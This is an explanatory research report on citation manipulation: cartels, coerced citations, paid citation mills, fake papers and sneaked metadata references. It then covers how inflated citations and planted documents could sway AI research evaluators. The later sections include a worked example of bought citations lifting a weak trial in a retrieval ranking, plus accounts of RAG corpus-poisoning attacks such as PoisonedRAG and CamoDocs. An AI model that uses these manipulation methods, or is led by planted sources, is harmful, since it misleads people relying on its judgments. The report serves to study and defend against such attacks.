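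About 6% of the reviews mentioned the reviewer's own papers. On later versions, these reviewers had a 14% chance of approving, against 51% for the others. That alone doesn't show self-interest, because reviewers who listed other people's papers were almost as reluctant to approve. Unlike them, however, reviewers who listed their own papers were not more likely to reject the article outright. They tended to withhold approval but let the authors revise, as someone waiting for a citation would.

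The researchers also looked at 441 reviews in which the reviewer suggested their own work and the article's first version had not cited the reviewer. Reviewers approved the second version 92% of the time if it cited them and 76% of the time if it didn't. This comparison was unplanned and covered different articles, so authors who added the citation may also have addressed the reviewer's other points more thoroughly. Since 76% approved without being cited, most of these reviewers were evidently not insisting on a citation.

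These journals publish signed reviews and have no academic editors who decide on papers, so the results may not carry over to journals with anonymous review. Signing a review may not be a strong deterrent, since a sample of 200 of these public reviews averaged only 1.2 views each per year.

*Reviewer-coerced citation* (Wren, Valencia and Kelso, 2019) describes a reviewer for the journal *Bioinformatics* who requested citations in every recent review the journal examined, an average of 35 per review. About 90% were to the reviewer's own papers, and the rest were to papers that cited the reviewer heavily and had the reviewer's name in their titles. The wording of the reviews strongly suggested that the reviewer's recommendation depended on authors adding the citations, and the journal banned the reviewer.

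Wren and Georgescu (2022), in *Detecting anomalous referencing patterns in PubMed papers*, found a public review in which the reviewer asked for 147 citations, mostly to one researcher, and wanted that researcher's name in the paper's title. When the authors didn't change the title, the reviewer rejected the paper.

### Why coerced citations are hard to spot

A cartel's members cite one another, but an author who yields to a reviewer gets an acceptance in return, not a citation. Hundreds of coerced authors may work in different countries and never have heard of each other. In the citation graph, their papers are not linked to each other but all cite the same few papers, much as they would if the authors had cited those few because they were useful.

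The evidence of coercion is in letters and reviews that journals usually keep confidential. Wren and colleagues point out that a persistent reviewer's reports go to different editors at different journals, so each editor may see only one excessive request and hesitate to make an accusation. Authors seldom complain, and an editor who does notice may only stop inviting that reviewer. The editors of *Bioinformatics* withheld the banned reviewer's name to preserve anonymity, though they thought the person would probably go on reviewing elsewhere. Reviewer anonymity can also conceal coercion by editors. Wren and Georgescu recount a case in which an editor used email pseudonyms so that requests to cite his papers seemed to come from a reviewer.

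In the 2012 survey, 57% of respondents said they would add unnecessary citations before submitting to a journal with a reputation for coercion. An editor at such a journal can therefore gain citations without sending a letter to request them, and the added references look like the authors' own choice.

Requests for many citations leave traces in the papers that comply. Authors who add thirty irrelevant references tend to put them in one block, often after a vague sentence about other work in the field. Wren and Georgescu calculated that when a paper cites a researcher who is not one of its authors, it cites that researcher 17 or more times in only about one case in 3,900. Of the 20,803 prolific authors they examined, between 0.4% and 1.1% received citations in clusters unusual enough to suggest repeated manipulation.

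They also estimated that about 16% had manipulated citations to some degree, but this assumes that citation patterns would be symmetrical if nobody cheated, which is hard to verify. To support the lower figures, they cite an Elsevier study of 69,000 reviews that found clear misconduct in 0.79%. The agreement may be a coincidence, since one figure is a share of authors and the other a share of reviews.

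A reviewer who asks for two or three citations is well within the normal range. The IJS rule required one citation per paper, so no single reference list would have looked odd. The pattern became visible only when someone counted citations across whole journals and read their instructions to authors.

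## Bought citations and fake papers in open indexes

A citation cartel needs members who can publish, and coercive citation needs an editor or reviewer with power over an author. Manipulating an open index such as Google Scholar requires neither, because the index accepts almost any document that looks like a paper. Google Scholar's software crawls the web, reads the reference lists of the papers it finds, and credits each listed work with a citation. Some of those papers come from journals, but others are files that someone uploaded to a preprint server, where authors post papers without waiting for peer review.

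Scopus covers only journals that an advisory board has approved, so a manipulator has to get a paper accepted by one of them. Google Scholar can count citations from a reference list posted on a public website. Richardson (2025), in *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation*, describes how Cyril Labbé exploited this in 2010. Labbé made Ike Antkare, a scientist he had invented, one of the most cited in history by using meaningless texts that all carried the same references.

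### Fifty citations for $300

*Citation manipulation through citation mills and pre-print servers* (Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that people also pay for such citations. An earlier version, *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024), describes the work in detail.

The team first asked whether Google Scholar's citation counts matter to anyone's career. It emailed more than 30,000 staff at ten top universities, and 574 (about 2%) replied. Most respondents who had evaluated other scientists considered citation counts, and over 60% of these got them mainly from Google Scholar. People who care about citations may have been more likely to reply, but that wouldn't obviously favour one database over another.

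The researchers then collected about 1.6 million Google Scholar profiles, starting with two of their own and following the lists of co-authors. They looked for authors whose citations had jumped at least tenfold in one year, and kept those whom a single paper had cited 18 times or more. This left 114 authors, and the team examined five of the most extreme. For one of them, ten papers cited the same 45 works. The team read 50 papers that cited the five authors, and in 18 of these the references to the author appeared only in the bibliography. Scopus lacked 96% of the citations that these authors had received in their best year, compared with 43% for similar authors. The search was meant to find examples, so it can't show how common the practice is.

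Next, the team invented an author at an invented university. They had ChatGPT write 20 papers on fake news under the author's name and posted them on three paper-sharing sites. The papers cited only one another, so that no real scientist would gain. Google Scholar gave the author 380 citations and an h-index of 19, which is what 20 papers produce if each cites the other 19. It ranked the author 36th in the world for research on fake news. It also created entries for papers that the team had listed as references but never written.

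One of the sites deleted the author's account and papers after two weeks, but the citations stayed on Google Scholar, so a manipulator can delete the papers and keep the citations. About a third of the papers that cited the five suspicious authors had also disappeared from their host sites, though the team couldn't tell whether the sites or the uploaders had removed them.

Finally, the researchers went to a citation mill, a service that sells citations, usually by uploading papers written to include them. They had found it through a ResearchGate account that hosted papers citing one of the five authors. The mill charged $300 for 50 citations and $500 for 100. The team bought 50 for the invented author and supplied ten papers for the mill to cite. Within 40 days, the invented author had received all 50 citations from five new papers. Two of those papers mentioned none of their references in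 the text, and the other three left out most of theirs. The bibliographies also cited other authors in bulk, so the mill probably fills several orders with each paper.

Four of the five papers discussed the politics of fake news but appeared consecutively in a special issue of a journal that mainly publishes chemistry. The mill therefore did use a journal for most of this order, but the journal evidently checked very little. The team looked through its other papers from the first half of 2023 and found 11 authors with suspicious bulk citations. Eight different papers had each cited the same 33 works by one of these authors, for a total of 264 citations.

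Ibrahim and colleagues propose a way to detect bulk delivery, in which single papers each cite the same author many times. An author's c²-index is the largest number n for which n papers each cite the author at least n times. Eminent scientists can also score highly, because other people often cite several of their works together. The team therefore multiplies the index by the share of the author's citations that come from those n papers. An author with an index of 40 who gets a tenth of their citations from those 40 papers has an adjusted score of 4. No Nobel laureate scored above 2, while four scientists from public scandals over citations or peer review all scored above 5. But the measure misses small purchases. If an author with 450 ordinary citations bought ten from each of five papers, the c²-index would be 5 and the adjusted score only 0.5.

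### Two fake journals

In April 2025, Richardson saw an advertisement in a WhatsApp group offering 100 citations for $300, compared with the $500 that the other mill had charged. The advertisement linked to the profile of an apparent customer, whose citations rose from 135 in 2023 to 1,223 in 2024. Some of these citations came from large publishers' journals, but many came from two fake journals that had reached Google Scholar through PhilPapers, an index of philosophy papers. One article in the fake journals was dated 2015 but discussed ChatGPT, which was released in 2022.

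Richardson downloaded all 385 articles from the two journals. The typical bibliography had about 80 entries, and around 3,000 references appeared in more than one article. From this and how often certain names recurred, he concluded that the business had served dozens of customers, possibly hundreds. He acknowledges that the estimate is rough, because his program counted the same reference in two formats as two references.

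PhilPapers removed both journals within about a week of Richardson's post. By then, Google had left another set of bought citations in place for a year after he and his colleagues exposed them, but it had taken only a week to remove those of Larry, a cat whose rise on Google Scholar had made the news. Richardson also found three cases in which Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary above its search results, cited articles from the fake journals. Papers written to carry citations can therefore become evidence in an AI system's answer, even if nobody intended that.

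### Identical reference lists on ResearchGate

ResearchGate, a networking site for scientists, lets members upload papers without peer review. *Citation Farming on ResearchGate* (Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) examines five suspicious accounts that had uploaded 2,988 papers to the site. The team found the accounts after one member came across a paper on Google Scholar that falsely named them as an author. About 1,000 of the uploads seemed intended to raise citation counts. The rest seemed intended to make the accounts look credible, and included genuine older papers, probably re-uploaded to claim co-authorship.

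The team looked for papers with exactly the same reference list. Even two papers on the same narrow question normally differ in some of their references, because their authors have read different things and make different points. A mill saves work by using one list many times. The researchers found 240 groups of papers with identical lists, and then calculated how much the cited authors gained:

| Author | Citations on ResearchGate | From the groups | Share |
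|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27 | 22 | 81% |
| B | 90 | 52 | 58% |
| C | 42 | 24 | 57% |
| D | 436 | 224 | 51% |
| E | 110 | 49 | 45% |

Author D is the more striking case, because author A has the highest share but only a few citations. Neither figure proves that the author paid. The researchers think mills include some works by uninvolved people to make the lists look natural, so they warn that anyone might appear in a group. That explanation is harder to apply to an author who appears in many groups with many different works.

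For comparison, the team ran the same search on a network of almost 35,000 high-energy physics papers. The search found 309 groups, more than on ResearchGate, but the physics collection was nearly 12 times as large. Physics had about 0.9 groups per 100 papers, compared with 8 on ResearchGate. Most of the physics groups were also tiny.

The physics data omit citations to papers outside the network. Suppose two physicists each cite ten papers and have only two in common, both inside the network, while the rest are outside it. In the data, their lists look identical. This omission makes honest physicists look worse than they are, so it can't explain the higher rate on ResearchGate.

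The ResearchGate data has a similar but more serious flaw. The site loads references a few at a time, and the team captured only about a quarter of them. Some lists that matched may have differed in the missing part, and other groups may have been missed. A sample of ordinary ResearchGate papers, collected in the same way, would have been a fairer comparison than physics. Still, missing references alone don't readily explain why half of author D's citations came from such groups.

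### References that appear only in the metadata

A manipulator can even add citations without changing a paper. When a publisher releases an article, it registers a DOI, a permanent identifier, usually with an agency called Crossref. It also sends Crossref the article's metadata, which normally includes the title, authors and reference list. Crossref doesn't check the list against the article. Databases such as Dimensions then count citations from the metadata, so a publisher can add citations by listing references that don't appear in the article.

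Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues first documented this in *Sneaked references* (2023). In 2022 they noticed an article with 107 citations but only 62 downloads after less than two months online. Google Scholar showed no citations to it, and the papers that supposedly cited it didn't mention it.

Most of the citations came from three journals of one Indian publisher. The team compared the reference lists on the publisher's website with those in Crossref and Dimensions. One article had seven references in its published version but 47 in Crossref, because somebody had added 40 that cited unrelated papers. Dimensions listed 13 of the added references and none of the seven real ones.

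Of the 65,836 references registered for 3,506 articles, at least 5,978 (9%) were extra. They belonged to just 230 articles, an average of 26 each. The true number may be higher, because the researchers compared only the lengths of the reference lists. In the example, all 13 references in Dimensions were false, but the article itself had only six fewer, so comparing lengths would count only six.

Some of the extra references were probably mistakes. For one article, Crossref listed the same 27 references four times. But carelessness doesn't explain why one researcher gained 3,103 citations and another 1,564. The extra references must have passed through the publisher's registration process, though the study doesn't establish who added them or whether the two researchers knew.

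This method works on databases that rely on publishers' records, whereas a fake upload works on an index that includes any document it finds. A large gap between citation counts from the two kinds of database is therefore a useful warning sign, though innocent gaps are common. Dimensions was missing at least 41% of the references that these journals had actually published.

### Authors who don't exist

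Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, was checking who had cited her work when she found a reworded copy of one of her own preprints. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* reported in spring 2026 that none of the copy's six listed authors existed, though three were given the same affiliations as O'Brien and her two co-authors. The copy cited many works unrelated to its subject.

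Grischa Liebel, one of O'Brien's co-authors, checked the citations to a conference paper by the researcher whom the copy cited most. The paper had 91 citations, all but four from preprint servers. Fifteen of the citing papers were on SSRN, a server owned by the publisher Elsevier. Liebel quickly found the originals they had plagiarised, and SSRN has since removed all 15. He also opened the citing papers on another server, arXiv, and couldn't find the citation in any of them.

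The researcher denied any involvement and said he had reported the papers himself. A second researcher, whom the copy also cited often, denied involvement too and asked SSRN to remove the copy. Nobody has publicly identified the uploader. The researchers who gain citations are the obvious suspects, but Liebel pointed out that someone could also create fake citations to a colleague's work to discredit that colleague. A mill could also have cited both researchers to disguise the citations its customers had paid for.

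Invented authors are sometimes recognisable by their names. For *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked several language models to make up scientists and found that each used certain names repeatedly. When asked 30 times for one fictional expert, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 used the name Elena Vasquez 66% of the time. When asked for a pair, it paired Vasquez with Marcus Chen 23% of the time. Real people have these names too, so the researchers also checked whether anyone by that name worked in the stated field at the stated institution.

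Their largest find was on Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, which gives every upload a DOI. They searched for two journals that had turned up alongside the invented names and found 1,655 suspicious records. The records listed publication dates between 2020 and 2023, but 99% of the DOIs were registered in March and April 2026, including 991 in March. The uploader could choose the publication date but couldn't change the registration date. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers, even though the search hadn't used her name. Most of the other names aren't ones that any model is known to produce often, so the evidence against those records is the false date and the fake journal.

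It is unclear who benefits from these records. The two journals have working websites, but the DOIs on those sites do not resolve, so the journals' owners may have wanted working ones from Zenodo. The papers cite genuine work, but by May 2026 those citations had not appeared in anyone's citation count, and Semantic Scholar had indexed none of the 1,655 records. Any index that collects DOI records automatically could still add them.

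Names may not remain a useful clue for long. Claude Opus 4.7, the newest model in the main test, used the name Elena Vasquez only 10% of the time. In *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026), Brzozowski says it may soon be harder to trace a text to a particular model by its names, because new models learn from a web already full of these names.

### References that language models invent by accident

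Many false references come from carelessness rather than manipulation. An author asks a language model for sources and pastes in a plausible but invented title without checking it. *Citation manipulation is on the rise*, from the publishers' association ALPSP, distinguishes these references from bought citations by who benefits. A fabricated reference benefits only the author who used it as a shortcut, while a bought citation benefits the customer. Mills increasingly sell citations in packages of 10, 25 or 50.

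Several audits in 2026 measured how common fabricated references have become. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an audit published in *The Lancet* and led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University. The share of biomedical papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two such references, and publishers had taken no action on more than 98%.

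Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from four large collections and estimated that 146,932 citations in 2025 were to works that a language model had made up. Topaz's team found only 4,406 in a collection of similar size, largely because it counted differently. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) explains that Topaz's team counted a reference only if its identifier didn't match the cited work and the title was also missing from major databases. Zhao and colleagues counted every title they couldn't trace, then subtracted the rate of such titles before language models were widely used. Their method estimates a total but doesn't identify which references are fabricated.

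These errors make deliberate manipulation harder to detect. A strange reference used to be a reason to question the author's motives, but now it may just mean that the author trusted a chatbot. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes thousands of suspected fabrications that paired an invented title with the identifier of a real but unrelated paper. A database that matches references by identifier could credit the real paper with a citation, much as if somebody had bought the citation.

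Bought citations and accidental fabrications can look different across many papers. Zhao and colleagues found that accidental fabrications are thinly spread, and that any real authors they name tend to be prominent already, with 58% more citations than authors in comparable genuine references. Bought citations tend to arrive in bulk and go to the same few works. In a single bibliography, though, an investigator may have no way to tell the two apart.

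Checking references by hand is also slow. For *GHOSTCITE* (2026), Xu, Qiu and colleagues ran a program over 2.2 million citations in papers on AI and computer security, and it flagged 2,530. Sixteen people spent about a month checking these and found that 739 were invalid and the rest were false alarms. The invalid citations appeared in about 1% of the papers. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, likewise found that most suspicious references were ordinary errors or mismatched records. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 77% of reviewers said they didn't check references thoroughly.

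Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of nonexistent works that have Google Scholar entries because other papers cite them. Someone who looks up such a reference will find a match, so even a careful check can now give the wrong answer. The same is true of the papers that Ibrahim's team cited but never wrote.

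## How inflated citations can reach an AI's ranking and verdict

Inflated citations can change an AI evaluator's answer only if the evaluator uses citation data at some point. Several systems do so by choosing and ranking papers by citation count, following references from one paper to the next, or showing the count to the model that reads the paper. The effect on verdicts is much less certain, because experiments have mostly tested these steps separately or used signs of authority other than citations.

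### Citation counts in search and ranking

OpenScholar, a system by Asai and colleagues, uses citation counts twice. First, a language model turns the question into keywords, and the program searches Semantic Scholar for each keyword and takes the ten matching papers with the most citations. Later, a reranker scores each passage for relevance, and the program combines that score with the paper's citation count, rescaled to make the two comparable.

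Whether bought citations get a paper into the keyword search results depends on the keyword. The ten most cited papers on "hypertension" have so many citations that fifty more would not get a weak trial into the top ten. If the keyword is the name of a new drug that only eight papers mention, all eight get in regardless of their citations. Buying citations matters between these extremes, such as when forty papers mention the drug and the tenth most cited has 30 citations. A trial with two citations would then miss the top ten, but fifty more would get it in. OpenScholar also searches by meaning and on the web, so a paper that misses the top ten may still be retrieved another way.

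OpenScholar's designers had reason to use citation counts, which are an easy way to find a field's representative work. Experts who compared its answers with human ones complained that it sometimes cited papers that were outdated or less relevant than the representative ones. Asai and colleagues suggest that data from citation networks could improve the search further, so future systems may rely on citations more heavily.

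Ai2's Paper Finder also includes citation counts in its final ranking. CiteGuard, an agent that finds the missing reference for a sentence, can sort its search results by either relevance or citation count. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested CiteGuard on 130 excerpts from computer science papers, each with one citation removed. The best version found the original reference 65% of the time, close to the 70% for people.

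Some rankings depend only on the text. *Organized Literature Synthesis with Attribution* (2025) describes an Ai2 system that ranks passages by how well they match the question, so bought citations would not change its scores.

A manipulator also needs the citations to appear in the index that the evaluator uses. OpenScholar's keyword search uses Semantic Scholar's counts, but the mill that sold fifty citations for $300 delivered them on Google Scholar. Semantic Scholar would count them only if it had also indexed the citing papers, and it had indexed none of the 1,655 suspicious records on Zenodo.

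### A worked example

Asai and colleagues' description of the ranking step doesn't give a formula, so the one below is only an illustration. Let c be a paper's citation count:

Score = relevance + 0.2 × log(1 + c) ÷ log(1001)

The logarithm makes each citation worth less than the one before. Dividing by log(1001) means that a paper with 1,000 citations gains exactly 0.2. Suppose a weak trial of the blood-pressure drug competes with a better one for the last place among the papers that the AI judge will read:

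| Paper | Relevance | Citations | Gain from citations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak trial | 0.74 | 2 | 0.032 | 0.772 |
| Better trial | 0.80 | 5 | 0.052 | 0.852 |
| Weak trial with 50 bought citations | 0.74 | 52 | 0.115 | 0.855 |

The weak trial now outscores the better one by 0.003. To make up a relevance gap of g, it needs a value of 1 + c more than 1001^(g/0.2) times its rival's. For a gap of 0.06 the factor is about 7.9, so the weak trial needs 47 citations in total, 45 of them bought. If the better trial had 200 citations, the weak one would need about 1,600. Bought citations therefore help most among papers that few people have cited, such as the first trials of a new drug. The first fifty add 0.083 to the score, but another fifty would add only 0.019.

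The result also depends on the weight of 0.2. With a weight of 0.1, the better trial would still rank higher, 0.826 to 0.797. The order of the two trials matters much less if the judge reads both.

### Following references

*Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes how PaperQA2, a research agent from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, follows citations. After a keyword search, a language model summarises the most promising passages and scores their relevance out of 10. Papers with a score of at least 8 become starting points. PaperQA2 then collects the papers they cite and the papers that cite them, and counts how many starting points each new paper is linked to. It discards papers linked to fewer than a third of the starting points and keeps up to 12 of the rest, choosing those with the most links and breaking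 ties in favour of papers with more citations.

In one case, six starting papers had 463 different references. One reference appeared in four of the papers, five appeared in three, 29 in two and 428 in only one. The program kept the six references that appeared in at least three papers and filled the other six places with the most cited of the 29.

Citation counts often matter more than this case suggests. In 45% of its recorded uses, the tool started from just one paper, so every linked paper had only one link. When more than 12 of these were available, the agent's selection depended only on their citation counts.

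If a cartel's papers are relevant enough to become starting points, each of their references to the weak trial counts as a link. Cartel papers on other subjects provide no links, but their citations still help the trial win ties. A new paper can also gain many links without a cartel by citing all the well-known trials of the drug, because the program looks for papers that cite the starting points. Honest review articles cite these trials too, so a long list of relevant references is no reason for suspicion.

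PaperQA2 takes reference lists from Semantic Scholar and Crossref. References that somebody has added to an article's Crossref record could therefore work as links, even if they don't appear in the article.

Following citations makes PaperQA2 better at finding the right source. Its accuracy also rose, though the gain was small enough to be chance (p = 0.069). Citations can lead the model to a paper, but the paper is useful only if it contains passages that the model scores as relevant.

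Most agents make less use of the citation graph. *SciNet* reports that existing agents rely mainly on keywords or embeddings. When asked for papers that cite a given work, PaSa, which follows citations, was right 20% of the time, and PaperQA2 was right 8% of the time. The public version of PaperQA2 lacks the citation tool, which may explain its low score. The researchers also asked for the most novel and most disruptive papers in a field, as measured by citation patterns, and no agent found even 5% of them. Agents that read the graph this poorly are unlikely to be affected by elaborate changes in its structure, but they are also unlikely to notice when most of a trial's citations come from the same six people.

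### Counts and journals in the prompt

PaperQA2 also gives the model information about the source, such as its citation count and journal, when the model summarises and scores a passage. The model may receive a count of 52 citations for a trial with no indication that 50 of them came from papers that never discuss the trial. A high impact factor can likewise make a journal's name count for more than it should.

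Skarlinski and colleagues measured how PaperQA2 performed without its citation tool and without its summarising step, but those tests don't isolate the effect of showing the citation count. Evidence on whether models respond to such information has to come from other experiments on which papers models choose and how AI judges treat signs of authority.

### Do language models favour highly cited papers?

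In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the references that language models chose with those that human authors chose. They took 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language technology and hid each sentence that contained a citation. They gave six models the sentences before and after the gap, the section heading, and the paper's title, venue and year. They then asked each model to write a replacement sentence and name as many real papers as the original had cited.

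The models named papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the papers humans chose for the same kind of citation. The difference was largest when the citation supported a claim. It was much smaller for citations that contrasted or disagreed with earlier work, where two of the models chose papers with fewer citations than humans did. If AI evaluators follow the same pattern, highly cited papers would gain most when the evaluator is looking for support for a claim.

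But these models named papers from memory, without being shown citation counts, and well-known papers are easier to remember because more texts discuss them. The comparison also leaves out references that the researchers couldn't match to a real record, which made up 18% to 60% of suggestions, depending on the model. A citation bought after a model's training ended can't affect what the model remembers, though it can still affect search results.

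In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) limited the influence of memory and reputation on models' citations as far as they could. They collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one). They kept the titles and abstracts but invented the authors' names, reassigned the years, and hid the journals and citation counts. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each wrote 120 short reviews or position pieces. For each piece, a model saw 30 randomly chosen papers and could cite at most ten.

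The models still concentrated their citations on the same few papers. The 12 most cited papers received between 23% and 30% of each model's citations, compared with about 16% if the model had chosen at random. Each model left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, even though each paper had appeared about 30 times. Models from different companies largely agreed on which papers to cite, and even the best mixture of models removed less than half of the excess concentration. Eight human experts who did 53 of the same tasks showed no clear shared preference, but one of them completed most of those tasks, so the human comparison is weaker than the number of experts suggests.

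The preference came mainly from the text. When the researchers moved titles and abstracts to different records, the citations moved with them. The text explained about 90% of the pattern in GPT-5 mini's choices, and the invented names and years explained about 5%. Most of that 5% came from surnames, which carried no information. The models tended to favour papers on core methods over applied ones.

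These results make Liu and colleagues' finding harder to interpret. Models may choose famous papers partly because those papers have the kind of content that models favour, whatever their citation counts. Models may also have learned during training what a much-cited paper reads like. In that case, past citations influence their choices, but fifty new ones probably wouldn't. The experiment covered a single topic and papers with 50 to 500 citations, so it can't show what a model would do if it saw one paper with two citations and another with thousands.

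The result depended on the limit of ten citations. Without it, models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no detectable preference. An AI evaluator that must cut a thousand candidates to a handful is closer to the limited case.

People may also try to manipulate which papers models cite. Ai2's *Making AI citations count with Asta* lists the papers that Asta cites most often. Its materials science list includes the paper on AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, with 82 Asta citations. Ai2 warns that the counts would lose their meaning if researchers began optimising their work for them, an example of Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Asta's citations could also raise ordinary citation counts, since researchers may copy references from its reports into their own papers.

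### How AI judges respond to references and authority

A citation count is a sign of authority, and AI judges respond to such signs. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites two earlier studies that found this. For *The Silent Judge* (2025), researchers labelled pairs of answers by author or date, then swapped the labels. Among the author labels, GPT-4o most strongly favoured "Expert". The judges also preferred answers labelled 2025 to answers labelled 1950. On one set of questions, the date labels shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% and Gemini's by 4%.

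A false sign of authority can mislead an AI judge even when the judge can check the evidence itself. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two AI judges checked whether a program had moved 200 rows of data to a new database. Both confirmed that all the rows had arrived, but the one that had also received a false assessment attributed to an expert ruled that the program had failed. A judge reading about a blood-pressure drug can't check the result by repeating the trial, so it has less evidence to weigh against a false sign of authority.

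In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) studied the references in 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions. The human evaluators who compared the answers had access to the cited papers, but the four AI judges didn't. The researchers estimated how much each feature of an answer changed its chance of winning, after accounting for its length and content.

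Both humans and AI judges preferred answers that drew on a wider variety of sources. An increase of one standard deviation in variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points with humans and by 5 to 7.5 points with the AI judges. Humans slightly preferred answers with fewer citations, one AI judge strongly preferred them, and two AI judges showed no significant preference. Padding an answer with references therefore wouldn't reliably make these judges prefer it.

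Hou and colleagues measured citation variety by entropy, which rises when an answer cites more sources or cites them more evenly. An answer that cites one paper five times has an entropy of 0, while one that cites five papers once each has an entropy of log₂ 5, or about 2.3. The measure doesn't account for whether the papers are independent, so five planted papers that support one another would score as well as five honest studies. The results are correlations, so they don't prove that variety itself caused the judges' preferences.

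The same researchers also damaged reference lists in a second, smaller collection of answers. Scrambling the words in the titles or changing the publication years lowered the judges' preference for the answer by 6 to 20 percentage points. All four judges penalised wrong past years more than future years, even though a paper cannot have been published in the future. Swapping the web addresses so that links led to the wrong papers lowered preference by only 2 to 4 points, and for two of the judges the drop could have been due to chance. The judges reacted to changes in the references, but this is weak evidence that they checked whether the references were valid. An invented reference with a sensible title and year would have none of these visible flaws.

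*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used a much simpler judge, a logistic model, and found that its preferences followed the number of citations in an answer. The study did not support the stronger claim that fabricated references as such fool the judge. The finding on citation counts seems to conflict with Hou and colleagues' mixed results, but every answer in their main collection had at least one citation. Having some references may help an answer more than lengthening an already long list.

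### The missing experiment

None of these studies changed only a paper's citation count and measured the effect on an AI evaluator's verdict on a claim. No such experiment appears to have been published, though one could easily have been missed among so many papers in the field. It would be fairly simple to run. An AI judge could read two trials of a drug with opposite results, one with two citations and the other with five. The researchers would then raise the first trial's count to 52 and see how often the verdict changed. A second version could let the judge run its own search, so that the count also affected the ranking.

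*CITECHOICE* (2026) came close to this design. It recorded AI searches, replayed them with one document presented differently, and checked whether the answer still cited that document. The new presentation raised the chance of a citation by an estimated 4.5 percentage points, but the study was too small to distinguish this from no effect. The number of times answers cited the document did change. However, the study changed the document's presentation rather than its citation record, and measured which sources received credit rather than whether the verdict was right.

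The case that bought citations can alter a ranking is currently strong because published designs use citation counts directly. The case that they can alter a verdict depends on combining that fact with evidence about other signs of authority. The effect on the verdict could be large when a bought citation determines which of two opposing trials the judge reads, and close to zero when the judge reads both and considers their methods.

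### Are planted documents like a citation cartel?

Corpus poisoning resembles the older manipulation of citations in several ways:

| Citation manipulation | Counterpart in corpus poisoning | What they share | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation cartel | Coordinated set of planted documents | An arrangement looks like independent agreement | A cartel's papers need only cite one another, but the planted documents have to support the same claim |
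| Author coerced into adding citations | Honest researcher misled by false data | A genuine paper serves somebody else's purpose | The coerced author knows that the reference is unnecessary, but the misled researcher doesn't know that the data are false |
| Citation mill | Mass-produced fake sources | Cheap documents appear in large numbers | A mill's papers can work through their reference lists alone, but a fake source has to work through its text |

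Counting sources is a poor test of a claim because one person can be behind ten papers that cite a trial, or ten web pages that repeat its result. A citation cartel aims to raise a metric, while someone who poisons a corpus aims to promote a claim. The citation counts of the six heart researchers in the earlier example would rise even if they published honest results that contradicted one another. By contrast, planted reports that disagree about whether the drug works would defeat their own purpose.

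A cartel also doesn't need to know what people will ask, because a higher citation count helps a paper in every search that uses the count. A planted document works only for questions that its text matches, so its author has to anticipate roughly what people will ask. But citations can't make up for a poor match. In the worked example, a paper whose relevance was 0.2 lower than a rival's would need about a thousand times as many citations to overtake it.

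Swaying an AI's verdict could also take far fewer planted papers than the number of citations needed to inflate an impact factor. The three reporting guidelines in the *International Journal of Surgery* added 3.4 points to its impact factor, but that took 1,185 citations in one year. A question about a treatment may depend on two or three trials, so one planted report could be a large part of the evidence. Skarlinski and colleagues found that PaperQA2 answered most questions correctly when it wrote from only five summaries. One false summary would be a fifth of that material, though the planted text would first have to rank above genuine papers to be included.

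Coordinated sources, such as planted web pages, can repeat a claim in different words without citing one another, and then the citation graph contains no trace of the coordination. A citation cartel can't avoid leaving citations, because its members want to be cited.

Damage is harder to repair when researchers have been misled than when they have been coerced. A coerced author can delete an unnecessary reference without changing the findings, but a researcher who has unknowingly analysed false data may have to withdraw the conclusion, and so may others who relied on it. The false claim also has the backing of a real person with a real record, unlike a claim published under an invented name.

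Paper mills come closest to combining the two methods, because the same article can be retrieved as evidence and inflate other papers' citation counts. Google's AI Overview, for example, cited articles from the fake journals that Richardson found. A manipulator could also combine the methods on purpose, by planting a trial report that matches the question and buying citations to lift it above a rival of similar relevance. The citations would not help in a system that ranks by text alone.

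## Planted documents, alone and in coordinated sets

A planted document has to meet two conditions before it can change an AI evaluator's answer. The evaluator has to retrieve it, and the model then has to believe it, in the sense that the answer adopts what the document claims. The chance of success is the product of the two:

Chance that the claim gets into the answer = chance of retrieval × chance of belief once retrieved

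A planted document affects a judge's answer only if the judge retrieves it and then relies on it. If the judge retrieves a fake trial of the blood-pressure drug half the time and relies on it in half of those cases, the trial affects a quarter of the judge's answers. Some documents meet only one condition. A page that repeats the insurer's question word for word may rank high but look like spam, while a convincing report that ranks 200th never reaches the judge.

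The best-known early attack is PoisonedRAG, which Wei Zou and three colleagues presented at a security conference in 2025. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching documents and giving them to a language model along with the question. A few false texts in a large collection could make a system give the attacker's chosen answer to a particular question. The texts ranked high because they contained the question itself, which also makes them easy to catch. Jung, Zheng and colleagues found in *CamoDocs* (2026) that a filter for documents that repeat the question cut PoisonedRAG's success rate below 12%. Their own attack avoids this repetition and succeeded on average 62% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini and 55% against Claude Haiku 4.5 with various defences in place.

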